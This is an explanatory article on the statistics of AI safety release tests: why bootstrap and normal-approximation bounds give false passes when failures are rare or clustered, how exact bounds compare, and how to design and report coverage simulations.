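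Li and Li calculate that an evaluator needs 59 touched decisions with no breaks, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three to support a 5% limit on the break rate among them. The three models in their final evaluation had 6, 11 and 50 touched decisions, so a gate built on the exact bound for these decisions would have rejected all three, including the one that the actual gate admitted. For future gates, they recommend specifying, before the evaluation starts, a bound that remains informative for rare events.

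*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests attacks that try to extract memorised text from language models. It warns that a bootstrap of all-zero results does not establish zero risk. For its own all-zero results, it gives the exact one-sided upper bound for no successes in 998 independent trials, which is 0.300%.

Intervals for graded scores can collapse in the same way. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a model by the difference between the scores a judge gives their responses. Sometimes two versions produce the same response in every draw, so all the differences are zero, and both the bootstrap interval and the ordinary Student's t interval shrink to a single point at zero. One remedy is to compute an exact bound on the probability that the two responses differ and multiply it by the largest possible difference in score, which is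 9 points on the paper's scale. After 64 identical draws, this method shows only that the average difference is within about half a point of zero. Narrowing that to 0.05 points would take 663 identical draws.

The same method works for harm scores that run from 0 to 1. After 350 scores of zero, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.85% of answers contain any harm, and therefore that the average harm score is at most 0.0085. This bound assumes every harmful answer scores 1, so it is loose for a model whose answers are often slightly harmful but never very harmful.

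### Runs with a few failures

After one failure, U is above zero but still unreliable. In the running example of 350 prompts, U is 3/350 after one failure and 5/350 after two, so the percentile bootstrap passes any model with at most one failure. At p = 1%, its false-pass rate is 13.5%, made up of 3.0% for no failures and 10.5% for one failure. The exact test passes only models with no failures, so its false-pass rate is 3.0%.

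After one failure in 350 prompts, the bootstrap simulates a model with that failure rate, not one at the tolerance. This matters mainly because the two models' results vary by different amounts when failures are rare. The number of failures has a standard deviation of 1.9 for a model at the tolerance, but only 1.0 for the simulated model. A lucky run therefore lowers the estimated failure rate and also makes that estimate look more precise than it is.

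BCa is erratic on such data. After one failure in 350 prompts, 37% of resamples have no failures and another 37% have exactly one, which ties with the original result. The bias correction depends on how the software counts these ties, and that can change the verdict. If the software counts none of them as below the original result, the corrected quantile is about 91%, U is 0.57%, and the model passes. If it counts half of them as below, the quantile is 99.6%, U is 1.14%, and the model does not pass.

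Adding prompts helps only in fits and starts, because the bootstrap raises its pass mark sooner than the exact test does. These are the false-pass rates at p = 1%:

| Prompts | Failures the bootstrap allows | Its false-pass rate | Failures the exact test allows | Its false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 60.5% | No result passes | 0% |
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 301 | 1 | 19.6% | 0 | 4.9% |
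| 350 | 1 | 13.5% | 0 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 1 | 4.0% | 1 | 4.0% |
| 501 | 2 | 12.3% | 1 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6.6% | 4 | 2.9% |

At 300 prompts the two tests are identical, but adding one more prompt quadruples the bootstrap's error. An evaluator who found no problem with the bootstrap at 300 or 500 prompts would have learned little about its error at 350.

The bootstrap passes more models than the exact test because it accepts runs with one failure, which also lets unacceptable models pass. With 350 prompts, it passes a model with p = 0.05% about 99% of the time, against 84% for the exact test, and a model with p = 0.5% about 48% of the time, against 17%. A developer might prefer the bootstrap because these pass rates make it look more powerful, but accepting one failure while keeping the claimed error rate requires 473 prompts.

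Anglin measured the effect on classifier recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds. With a true recall of 95%, the percentile bootstrap's nominal 95% interval covered the true value 66% of the time with 20 cases and 38% with 10. Perfect scores explain most of the misses. A classifier with 95% recall has a 36% chance of finding all 20 cases and a 60% chance of finding all 10, and the interval then contains only 100%. When the interval missed in these simulations, it was usually too high, which made the classifier look better than it was. In a safety test, an error in that direction is a false pass. Two-sided coverage counts misses in both directions together, so it does not show how many could lead to false passes.

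### Trials that come in clusters

Ten trials on each of 35 tasks carry less information than one trial on each of 350 tasks. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, 1 + ρ(b − 1), where b is the number of trials per cluster (here, a task) and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With b = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 350 trials carry about as much information as 184 independent ones.

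A bootstrap that resamples single attempts ignores this loss, so U comes out too low. Formulas that assume independence fail for the same reason. In one of Anglin's simulations, 5 to 50 people each contributed about 30 texts, with ρ near 0.1. A normally reliable interval that ignored the grouping covered the true value only about 65% of the time.

The cluster bootstrap avoids this if the cluster is the unit the evaluator could have drawn differently. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models misuse stored memories, resamples whole prompt entries with replacement because responses to the same prompt are not independent. The paper states that this still assumes the entries are an independent sample of the situations the benchmark represents.

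Even when the bootstrap resamples the right unit, it still breaks down on runs without failures. In the extreme case where a system fails either all ten attempts at a task or none, a system with p = 1% completes 35 tasks without a failure 70% of the time. In those runs U is zero, so the system passes, and the cluster bootstrap has a false-pass rate of 70%.

Bootstrap intervals can also fall short of their stated coverage when correlation is milder. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often AI auditors catch defective programs and how often they object to correct ones. Since one programming problem could contribute two programs, Dong resampled problems, then ran simulations to check whether the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% of the time. With 110 programs from 56 problems and a true rate of 3%, coverage was about 80%. With 150 programs from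 143 problems, it was about 89%. Coverage was close to 95% at the higher rates that the paper's main results rely on.

Much of the shortfall in coverage arises because the events are rare. In a sample of 110, one event gives an upper limit of about 3/110, or 2.7%, so the interval misses a true rate of 3% whenever the sample contains one event or none. The 80% figure comes from a simulation that assumed correlation within problems (a concordance of 0.5), so it is a reason for caution about intervals of this kind, not the measured coverage of any interval in the paper. Dong sensibly reported any result based on five or fewer events as a count. Two other interval constructions, meant for comparing auditors, covered the true difference 42% and 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and Dong discarded both.

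Even when failures are plentiful, having few clusters makes U too low. The bootstrap estimates the variation between clusters from the sampled clusters but, unlike a method based on Student's t distribution, does not allow for the error in that estimate. For an average, the percentile bootstrap's margin is about 4% shorter than the t-based margin with 40 clusters, 15% shorter with 10 and 31% shorter with 5. Repeating each task more often does not help, because the number of clusters stays the same.

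The shortfall grows when a test makes several claims at once. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare ways of running AI agents and compute ten bounds from 40 tasks. They use a multiplier bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and multiplies its deviation from the average by a random number drawn from the bell curve. They aimed for 95% familywise coverage, meaning that all ten bounds should be right at once in 95% of datasets. In simulations of four situations with no real effect, coverage was between 90.55% and 93.50%. The chance of at least one wrong bound was therefore as high as 9.45%, nearly double the intended 5%.

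Xu and colleagues then tried a more cautious rule, which takes each margin from the t distribution and divides the 5% error allowance equally among the ten claims (the Bonferroni correction). Familywise coverage rose to between 96.40% and 97.55%, but power fell. With 40 tasks, weighted so unevenly that they counted for about 20, the chance of detecting a real ten-point drop in performance fell from 10.95% to 3.90%. With 200 tasks that counted for 100, it fell from 48.10% to 40.25%. Using 80 tasks that still counted for only 20 added almost no power. They describe the rule as a tested safeguard because their proof covers only large numbers of clusters.

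A t correction multiplies the estimated spread, so it has no effect when that estimate is zero. For clustered tests with very few failures, the evaluator can count each task once, as failed if any attempt failed, and apply the exact bound to the tasks. This is valid because the share of tasks with at least one failure cannot be smaller than the failure rate per attempt. With no failures in 35 tasks, the bound is 8.2%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 tasks with no failures. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* takes this approach when it attacks one text repeatedly and reports success per text for a stated number of attacks.

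Counting tasks wastes information if the attempts are nearly independent. A model with p = 0.05% that attempts 299 tasks ten times each would finish without a failure only 22% of the time, whereas an exact test on 2,990 independent attempts would almost always pass it. But after a run with no failures, the data can't show whether the attempts were independent, because the estimate of the correlation ρ is zero divided by zero. An evaluator who wants to count repeated attempts as extra evidence therefore has to get an estimate of ρ from elsewhere.

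It is better to spend the budget on new tasks from the start. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.1, Anglin calculates that 400 texts give a margin of 4.3 percentage points if 40 people wrote ten each, and 9.3 points if eight people wrote fifty each.

### Worst-case scores

Some safety claims concern the worst response a system gives. The bootstrap is unreliable for an average when failures are rare, and it does not work for a maximum. Let M be the highest of n observed scores. One bootstrap draw misses M with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 37%, as n grows. The resampled maximum can never exceed M, and it equals M with probability close to 1 − 1/e, the 63% given earlier.

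The 95th percentile of the resampled maxima is therefore M itself. The "upper confidence bound" is just the worst score in the sample, and the system passes whenever that score is below the limit. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces a response that scores over the limit. A test of 350 prompts has a 70% chance of including none of these prompts. The rarer they are, the more likely the test is to miss them all, so the worst-case false-pass rate is 100% for a test of any size.

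Subsampling can correct the bound if the scores thin out near their maximum in a known, regular way. For scores spread evenly from zero up to an unknown limit, the correct 95% bound after 350 prompts is only 0.86% above the highest score observed. Subsampling does not help with the case evaluators worry about, a rare prompt whose score is far above all the others, because the subsamples contain no information about a prompt that was not in the test.

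An evaluator can avoid the problem by making a claim about the proportion of prompts that draw a response over the limit, instead of about the maximum. If none of 350 randomly sampled prompts draws such a response, then with 95% confidence at most 0.85% of the prompts in the sampled population do. This claim is weaker than saying that no prompt does, but random sampling can support it.

Tests that report the worst category, such as the attack type with the highest failure rate, behave differently because the categories are a fixed list and each has its own sample. When two categories tie for the highest true rate, the bootstrap misjudges how the highest observed rate varies, but for an upper bound the error is on the cautious side. In each resample, the highest rate is at least as large as every category's own rate, so the bound for the maximum is at least as high as each category's separate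 bootstrap bound.

A bootstrap pass mark can pass an unacceptable system when the test has small categories. Suppose the 350 prompts cover ten categories with 35 prompts each, and a system is unacceptable if it fails 5% or more of the time in any category. A system that fails 5% of the time in one category and never in the others has a 16.6% chance (0.95³⁵) of showing no failures in the test. If that happens, U is zero and the system passes.

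A sound version gives each category its own exact test at the 5% level and passes the system only if all ten succeed. No Bonferroni correction is necessary. An unacceptable system has at least one bad category, it has to pass the test in that category to pass overall, and it does so at most 5% of the time. (The agent study differs because each of its ten claims could succeed alone, so an error in any of them would have counted.)

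Small tests often reject acceptable systems. With 59 prompts per category, no failures are allowed, and a model that fails on 0.5% of prompts in every category, a tenth of the rate each category tolerates, passes the test only 5% of the time. With 93 prompts per category and one failure allowed in each, it passes 44% of the time. With 153 prompts per category, or 1,530 in total, and three failures allowed in each, it passes 93% of the time.

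### What the repairs cost

The table below compares the repairs for independent pass/fail trials. The first four columns use the running example of 350 prompts and a 1% tolerance. The last column gives the smallest number of prompts at which a model with no failures can pass.

| Method | Bound after a clean run | Passes a model with p = 1% | Passes a model with p = 0.05% | Smallest test with a possible pass |
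|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% | 13.5% | 99% | 1 |
| Student's t | 0% | 13.5% | 99% | 2 |
| Wilson | 0.77% | 3.0% | 84% | 268 |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.85% | 3.0% | 84% | 299 |
| Bootstrap plus one invented failure and one invented success | 0.85% | 3.0% | 84% | 299 |
| Bootstrap plus two of each | 1.41% | 0% | 0% | 497 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 862 |
| Hoeffding | 6.5% | 0% | 0% | 14,979 |

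The Wilson bound uses the bell curve, but calculates the standard deviation from the failure rate under test instead of the observed rate. After k failures, the bound is the failure rate at which k lies 1.645 standard deviations below the expected count. It therefore stays above zero after a run with no failures, and it needs about a tenth fewer prompts than the exact bound. However, the smaller test exceeds a 5% error limit, since a model with p = 1% passes a 268-prompt test 6.8% of the time. Anglin regards Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and a simplified relative of Wilson, the Agresti-Coull interval, as all reasonable for reporting a classifier's accuracy, and prefers Agresti-Coull. For a release decision with a stated 5% limit, the exact bound is worth the 31 extra prompts because it guarantees that limit.

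Adding invented outcomes, or pseudo-counts, to the bootstrap makes its bound match the exact one closely at the 5% level, but this is partly luck. After a clean run, the adjusted bound is 3/(n + 2) and the exact bound is close to 3.00/n. The match fails at a nominal level of 1%, where the adjusted bootstrap passes a clean run of 399 prompts but the exact test requires 459. A model with a true failure rate of p = 1% would get through 399 prompts without a failure 1.8% of the time. Even at the 5% level, the false-pass rate can slightly exceed the nominal one. With 599 prompts, for example, the adjusted bootstrap allows two failures and has a false-pass rate of 6.2%.

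Adding two of each overcorrects. Anglin found that for accurate classifiers and samples under 50, coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% because the whole interval was below the true performance. In a safety test, this error causes good systems to fail rather than bad ones to pass.

For clustered data, Anglin adds one invented cluster that contains one success and one failure. In simulations of 20 people with about 30 texts each and mild correlation, this brought coverage to 94.7% with the hierarchical bootstrap and 91.7% with the cluster bootstrap. In the extreme example of 35 tasks with ten identical outcomes each, the invented cluster is too small to change the result. After a clean run, U is about 0.89%, so the system passes, and the false-pass rate is still 70%.

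The empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding bounds hold for any score with known limits, and both keep a margin when every observation is zero, as Zhang and colleagues note. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of trials and the range of the scores, so it stays the same however little the data vary. Empirical Bernstein uses the observed variation and adds a term for what the sample may have missed, so it needs far fewer trials when harm is rare. Neither is a sensible choice for plain pass/fail data. For graded harm scores they are sometimes the only bounds with a guarantee, and an evaluator who needs that guarantee should plan for a test about three times as large as the pass/fail arithmetic suggests.

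Pseudo-counts are more useful for statistics with no exact bound, such as the F1 score. When Anglin simulated texts of which 10% were true cases, the plain bootstrap's 95% interval for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, and often fell short of 95% with up to 300. Adding one invented text of each kind (a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection) raised coverage to about 95% or more almost everywhere. The evidence for this fix comes from the simulation, so an evaluator using a different statistic, confidence level or grouping of trials has to rerun the simulation for that case.

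## Coverage studies: running the test many times against a known truth

A coverage study tests a statistical method on simulated data. The researcher invents a system with a known failure rate, generates many datasets from it, runs the method on each one and counts the wrong answers. This is unnecessary for independent pass/fail trials, because the binomial distribution gives the false-pass rate exactly. Simulation is the main tool when trials are correlated, scores are graded, or the pass mark comes from a computation with no usable formula.

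### The procedure

Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, divide the planning into five parts, known as ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. For a safety test, the aim is to find out whether the false-pass rate stays within α. The estimand is the quantity that the test makes a claim about, usually p. The method is the test itself, and the performance measure is the share of datasets that pass. The data-generating mechanism is the recipe by which the computer produces outcomes, and it usually takes the most thought. The study then runs as follows:

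1. Write the recipe so that it matches the real test in the number of tasks and attempts, and set the true failure rate to τ.
2. Generate one dataset.
3. Run the complete test on it, including any rule for discarding trials or repeating the test, and record whether the system passes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times and count the passes. The simulated system is unacceptable, so every pass is a false pass.
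5. Divide the count by R to estimate the false-pass rate, and attach an interval. The simulated datasets are independent, so the Clopper-Pearson method works here.
6. Repeat the whole exercise for several failure rates above τ, and for some below it to measure power.

In the running example of 350 prompts with p = 1%, a study of 10,000 datasets would produce about 1,350 false passes for the percentile bootstrap and about 300 for the exact test. Including the exact test adds almost no work and checks the code, because its false-pass rate is already known to be 3.0%. If its rate in the study were 6%, the evaluator would know to look for a bug.

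Some software resets the random-number generator to a fixed starting point each time it runs. Simulated datasets can then repeat, leaving a study of 10,000 datasets with far fewer distinct ones. This bug is especially likely in studies of the bootstrap, which draws its own random numbers. Morris and colleagues advise setting the starting point once, at the beginning of the study, and saving the generator's state before each dataset so that anyone can recreate a dataset that caused trouble. To detect a reset, they suggest running the software twice and checking whether the generator ends in the same state both times.

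### How many datasets are enough

A simulated false-pass rate has sampling error, called Monte Carlo error. If the true false-pass rate is r, the standard error of an estimate from R runs is √(r(1 − r)/R). The second column below gives this standard error for a test whose true false-pass rate is exactly 5%. The third gives the 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate if the study finds no false passes.

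| Datasets (R) | Standard error at a true rate of 5% | Upper bound after no false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.26 points | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.49 points | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | 0.03% |

A study with 300 datasets can detect a badly broken test but may miss a mildly broken one. If the true false-pass rate were 7%, about one such study in ten would still find a rate of 5% or less. Finding no false passes in 300 datasets is good evidence that a test's error rate is at most 5%, but not that it is at most 0.1%, which would require 2,995 datasets without a false pass. The calculation is the same as for a model with no observed failures.

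Morris and colleagues calculate that 1,900 datasets reduce the standard error to half a percentage point if coverage is about 95%, and that 10,000 are enough whatever the coverage is. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* sets a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, which requires 9,604 simulations in the worst case, when coverage is 50%. At 95% coverage, the same formula gives 1,825. A few thousand datasets are therefore enough for most purposes.

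Many published simulation studies do not report Monte Carlo standard errors. When Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 from one medical statistics journal, 93 did not mention them. Of the 87 that stated the number of datasets, only four gave a reason for choosing that number. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from three psychology journals and found that many had the same gaps.

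Simulation takes a very large number of datasets to show that a false-pass rate is below α when the two are close. The exact test with 473 prompts has a false-pass rate of 4.98%, and showing by simulation that this is below 5% would take about three million datasets. With 10,000 datasets, the evaluator could typically claim only that the rate is at most about 5.4%. A designer who expects to rely on simulation should therefore aim for a false-pass rate somewhat below α, to leave room for Monte Carlo error.

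Picking the highest of many observed false-pass rates also tends to overstate the true worst rate. Suppose a study covers 100 simulated situations, and the true false-pass rate is exactly 5% in every one. The highest observed rate will typically be about 8% with 300 datasets per situation, and about 5.6% with 10,000. To correct for this, researchers can rerun the worst situation with new random numbers and report the second result.

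### Average coverage and the rates near the tolerance

The coverage of an approximate interval depends on the true failure rate, so a study's results depend on which rates it simulates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the intervals that researchers commonly put around language models' benchmark scores. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues repeated their experiments five times with new rates and datasets each time, and the standard errors were about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

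A coverage of 92.5% does not sound alarming, but it is an average over rates that mostly have nothing to do with safety. Only about one in 100 rates drawn in this way is a failure rate below 1%. The binomial distribution gives the coverage of the same interval, the Wald interval, at any single rate. These are the figures for 100 questions:

| True failure rate | Intervals that contain it | Intervals entirely below it | Intervals entirely above it |
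|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 11.8% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 86.6% | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 36.6% | 0.1% |

The low coverage at 1% comes from runs with no failures, where the interval shrinks to zero. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so these runs make up only about 1% of the datasets, compared with 37% when the failure rate is 1%. An evaluator who chose this interval for its 92.5% average and set a tolerance of 1% would pass more than a third of the models whose failure rate is exactly 1%.

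Two-sided coverage can mislead even at a single true rate. In the row for 10%, coverage is 93.2%, close to the nominal 95%, but most of the misses are intervals entirely below the true rate, which can produce a false pass. A test that passes a system when the upper end of the interval is below 10% has a claimed false-pass rate of 2.5% but an actual rate of 5.8%. A coverage study for a safety test should therefore count intervals below the true rate separately from those above it, or count passes.

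Bowyer and colleagues also checked fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each. Even the highest corresponds to a 5% failure rate, five times the tolerance in the running example. Their advice to use Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks is sound, but the 92.5% figure should not be applied to a test of rare failures.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports the worst result as well as the average. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI tests, and bases its choices on simulation. For pass/fail data, Arawjo simulated 12 pass rates from 2% to 98% in tests of up to 100 items, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and size. Arawjo then repeated the exercise with real results, drawing small samples from large benchmark runs and treating the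 score on the full benchmark as the truth. The real results came from 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark in a public collection, and from six other models that Arawjo ran on up to nine benchmarks each. The nominal coverage is 95% throughout:

| Interval | Average, simulated data | Worst case, simulated data | Average, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
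| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

Coverage as low as 16.6% is expected when failures are rare and samples are tiny. If a model passes 98% of items, a sample of ten contains at least one failure only 18.3% of the time. When a sample contains no failures, the bootstrap interval always misses the true rate.

The bootstrap does much better on real data, where its coverage rises from 85.5% with 15 items to 95.3% with 100. On simulated data it is still only 91.4% with 100. This is probably because the real pass rates were less extreme. Seven of the 12 simulated rates lie within ten points of 0% or 100%. The average bootstrap interval was also wider on the real data (0.24 against 0.18), as expected if the real rates were nearer 50%. With 100 items, the bootstrap's coverage is only 63% for a model that fails on 1% of items,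 so an evaluator who saw only the real-data results might wrongly conclude that it is safe at that size.

Considering worst-case coverage as well as the average can change which method is chosen. For comparing two models on the same items, Arawjo considered a modified May-Johnson interval, which had an average coverage of 96.2% and was narrower than the main alternative, the Bonett-Price interval. But its coverage fell to 80% in the worst setting, against 91.7% for Bonett-Price, and Arawjo chose Bonett-Price. These simulations used only 300 datasets per setting, so a method with a true coverage of 95% everywhere could easily show a minimum near 92% by chance across a hundred settings. A minimum of 80% is far too low to be explained by chance.

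Averaging can hide the problem even if a study counts false passes directly. With 350 prompts and a tolerance of 1%, the percentile bootstrap passes 13.5% of the time at p = 1%, 3.2% at 1.5%, 0.7% at 2%, and almost never at 3% or 5%. The average over these five unacceptable rates is 3.5%, so the test would look acceptable if a study reported only the average, even though its worst-case rate is nearly three times the nominal level. Adding models with even higher p would lower the average further without improving the test.

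Morris and colleagues recommend against averaging a method's performance over different true values, because it should work at each one. They are less worried about variation between datasets that share one true value. In their demonstration, a standard interval had 95.0% coverage over 30,000 datasets, but 91.5% in the third of datasets with the smallest estimated standard errors and 98.0% in the third with the largest. This is normal for a valid method. A false-pass rate, like coverage, is defined over all the datasets that a given system could produce.

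### How the simulated world decides the result

A false-pass rate from a coverage study applies to the conditions that the study simulated. In the example below, an evaluator runs 350 attempts, treats them as independent, and passes a model only if none fails. In every row, each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, which makes the model barely unacceptable. The rows differ only in how the failures cluster within tasks.

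| Simulated world | Correlation within tasks (ρ) | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 350 independent attempts | 0 | 3.0% |
| 35 tasks, ten attempts each; one task in ten gives ten identical outcomes | 0.1 | 4.1% |
| 35 tasks, ten attempts each; failure rates vary smoothly between tasks | 0.1 | 8.6% |
| 35 tasks, ten attempts each; the model fails 10.9% of attempts on 9.2% of tasks and none on the others | 0.1 | 10.3% |
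| 35 tasks, five with 58 attempts and thirty with two; failure rates vary smoothly | 0.1 | 22.3% |
| 35 tasks, ten attempts each; failure rates vary smoothly | 0.5 | 35.8% |
| 35 tasks, ten attempts each; all ten outcomes identical | 1 | 70.3% |

("Vary smoothly" means that the tasks' failure rates follow a beta distribution, the usual choice for such simulations.)

Three of these worlds have the same failure rate, correlation and number of attempts per task, but their false-pass rates range from 4.1% to 10.3%, so the correlation alone does not determine the false-pass rate. Adjusting for the design effect, which means treating the run as 184 independent attempts, gives a predicted rate of about 16%, which is too high for all three. The false-pass rate depends on how likely a whole task is to produce no failures, and that depends on the shape of the variation between tasks.

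Unequal clusters raise the false-pass rate further. Moving most of the attempts onto five tasks raises it from 8.6% to 22.3%, even though the total numbers of tasks and attempts stay the same. An evaluator might do this without noticing, by letting an automated tool generate many variants of the few scenarios that are easiest to vary.

Coverage also depends on how trials are sampled. Anglin found 65% coverage for an interval that ignored authorship when the samples had about 30 texts per person. When Anglin instead drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole simulated population, the same kind of interval had about 95% coverage. Similarly, a simulation that draws prompts at random would make a test look sound even when the real prompts come in batches.

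Missing outcomes can bias the failure count. Suppose that half of all failures leave no score, perhaps because the agent crashes the test environment, while successes always get one. The evaluator discards unscored attempts and runs new ones until 350 have scores. A model with p = 1% then shows failures at a rate of only 0.5%, and 17% of the time it has no failures in 350 scored attempts. A bigger test does not help, because with 1,000 scored attempts the exact test allows four failures and this model passes about 44% of the time. Morris and colleagues explain that when an estimate is biased, the interval narrows around the wrong value as more data are added. Counting every unscored attempt as a failure would bring the false-pass rate of the 350-attempt test back to 3.0%.

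An analysis can also fail to return a result. BCa is undefined when all outcomes are identical, because its skewness term is zero divided by zero. In a test of 100 prompts at p = 1%, this happens in 37% of datasets. In every other dataset the BCa bound is above 1%, so the model fails the test. A coverage study that dropped the undefined results would therefore report no false passes. But an evaluator who sees no failures in 100 prompts and gets an error message from the software may well pass the model, and doing so every time gives a false-pass rate of 37%. Morris and colleagues advise counting missing results before anything else. They also point out that an analyst whose first method fails will usually try another, so a study may need to simulate that sequence. For a release test, the simplest solution is to decide beforehand that a system does not pass if the analysis gives no result.

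### Choosing worlds that could embarrass the test

A coverage study in which every dataset satisfies the test's assumptions mostly checks the algebra and the code. To learn how the error rate changes when an assumption fails, the designer has to list the assumptions and simulate data that violate each one. For the zero-failure rule above, the list would include independent attempts, equal numbers of attempts per task and complete scoring.

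The designer should also combine these violations, because they can interact. In the table, unequal task sizes have no effect when attempts are independent, since any 350 independent attempts give a false-pass rate of 3.0%. When attempts are modestly correlated, unequal task sizes more than double the false-pass rate. Varying one factor at a time from the ideal case would not reveal this effect. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to vary factors together. If running every combination takes too much computing, they suggest running a balanced selection, or using the results so far to predict the outcome of an untried combination and then testing that prediction.

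Unrealistic worlds, such as one in which all ten attempts at a task have the same outcome, are worth including because they show how bad the error can get and in which direction. The realistic range can come from evidence outside the test, such as the correlation between attempts in earlier models that failed often enough to measure it. The study should cover the number of prompts that the evaluator will use and a few numbers just above and below it, because a bootstrap test can look sound at 300 prompts and fail at 301.

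Basing a simulation on real data can make it more credible, but the simulation can't produce false passes if the failure rate in the data is below the tolerance. Morris and colleagues note that resampling a dataset simulates an endless population with exactly the features of that dataset. Resampling a run with one failure in 350 prompts therefore simulates a model that is acceptable at a tolerance of 1%, so every pass is correct and the pass rate measures the test's power. To study false passes, the designer can keep the real structure of tasks and attempts but must raise the failure rate to the tolerance or above.

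Morris and colleagues also warn against giving a method information that would not be available in real use. The person writing the simulation knows that ρ is 0.1 and may be tempted to give the test that value. The simulated test should receive only the data that a real one would, and it should handle runs without failures, where the estimate of ρ is undefined.

### Reporting the worlds in which the test failed

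A designer who tries twenty worlds and publishes only the fifteen in which the test worked makes the test look more reliable than it is. Writing down the worlds, the number of datasets and the criterion for success before running anything makes this harder to do, even by accident. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a template for such a plan, ADEMP-PreReg, which follows the five parts set out by Morris and colleagues. For each world, the report should then give the settings, the number of datasets, the number of false passes with an interval, and the number of runs without a result. Dong's study of automated auditors is a good example of reporting failures, because it includes the poor coverage of the two rejected interval methods.

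A failure in one world does not always disqualify a test, but it limits what the evaluator may claim. For the zero-failure rule with 35 tasks of ten attempts each, and failure rates that vary smoothly between tasks, the false-pass rate stays within 5% as long as the correlation is below about 0.04. An honest summary would state that limit and add that the rate is 8.6% at a correlation of 0.1, and 22.3% if most of the attempts fall on five tasks. A reader who has measured the correlation in similar systems can then judge whether the 5% claim applies.

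If the designer changes the test because of a failure, they have to run the new version in all the worlds again, including those where the old one worked. For instance, requiring one clean attempt at each of 299 tasks removes the problem of correlation within tasks, but not the problem of missing scores. If half of all failures go unscored and the evaluator replaces those attempts, a model with p = 1% passes the new test 22% of the time.

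## From simulated cases to a guarantee for a whole class of unsafe systems

A coverage study simulates a finite list of true values, but the nominal level is a claim about every unacceptable system. An evaluator who simulates failure rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, and finds few enough false passes at each, still can't be certain that the same holds at 1.3%. For some tests, a short argument is enough to cover the values in between. For others, the evaluator needs a bound on how much the false-pass rate can differ between similar systems.

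### When one simulated value is enough

In the running example, simulating at p = 1% is enough. Suppose each of the 350 prompts gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the model fails wherever that number is below p. Raising p then turns some successes into failures and never the reverse. If an extra failure can't help a model pass, as in the exact binomial test, raising p can't increase the pass rate, so the worst case is p = τ, which is 1% here.

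The argument also covers some adaptive stopping rules. Suppose an evaluator runs 299 prompts and passes the model if there are no failures. After exactly one failure, the evaluator continues to 473 prompts and passes the model if there are no more failures. Used alone, either pass mark (no failures in 299 prompts, or at most one in 473) has a false-pass rate just under 5%. Used together, they pass a model with p = 1% in 7.6% of tests, because the second look adds 2.6 points to the 4.95% from the first. An extra failure still never helps a model pass, so 7.6% is the worst case, and this one calculation refutes the 5% claim.

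Correlation within tasks adds a second unknown, ρ. If the tasks' failure rates follow a beta distribution with a fixed ρ, raising p still lowers the pass rate, so the worst case has p = τ. For the zero-failure rule with 35 tasks of ten attempts each, the false-pass rate rises with ρ, so an evaluator who can defend an upper limit on ρ needs to simulate only at that limit. This shortcut fails for a test that estimates ρ from the data and adjusts its pass mark accordingly, because more correlation makes clean runs more likely but also tends to make the pass mark stricter, and either effect could be larger.

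### Where the worst case can hide

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, A and B, and runs 175 prompts on each. The version with fewer failures (a coin toss settles ties) gets 175 more prompts and passes if it has no failures in all 350. A false pass means passing a version that fails on 1% or more of prompts. With A's failure rate at exactly 1%, the false-pass rate depends on B as follows:

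| B's failure rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 5.4% |
| 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 3.0% |

A coverage study that tried B only at 0.5% and 1.5% would miss the one row with an error rate above 5%. The error rate jumps at 1%, where passing B becomes an error, and then falls because a worse B is less likely to pass.

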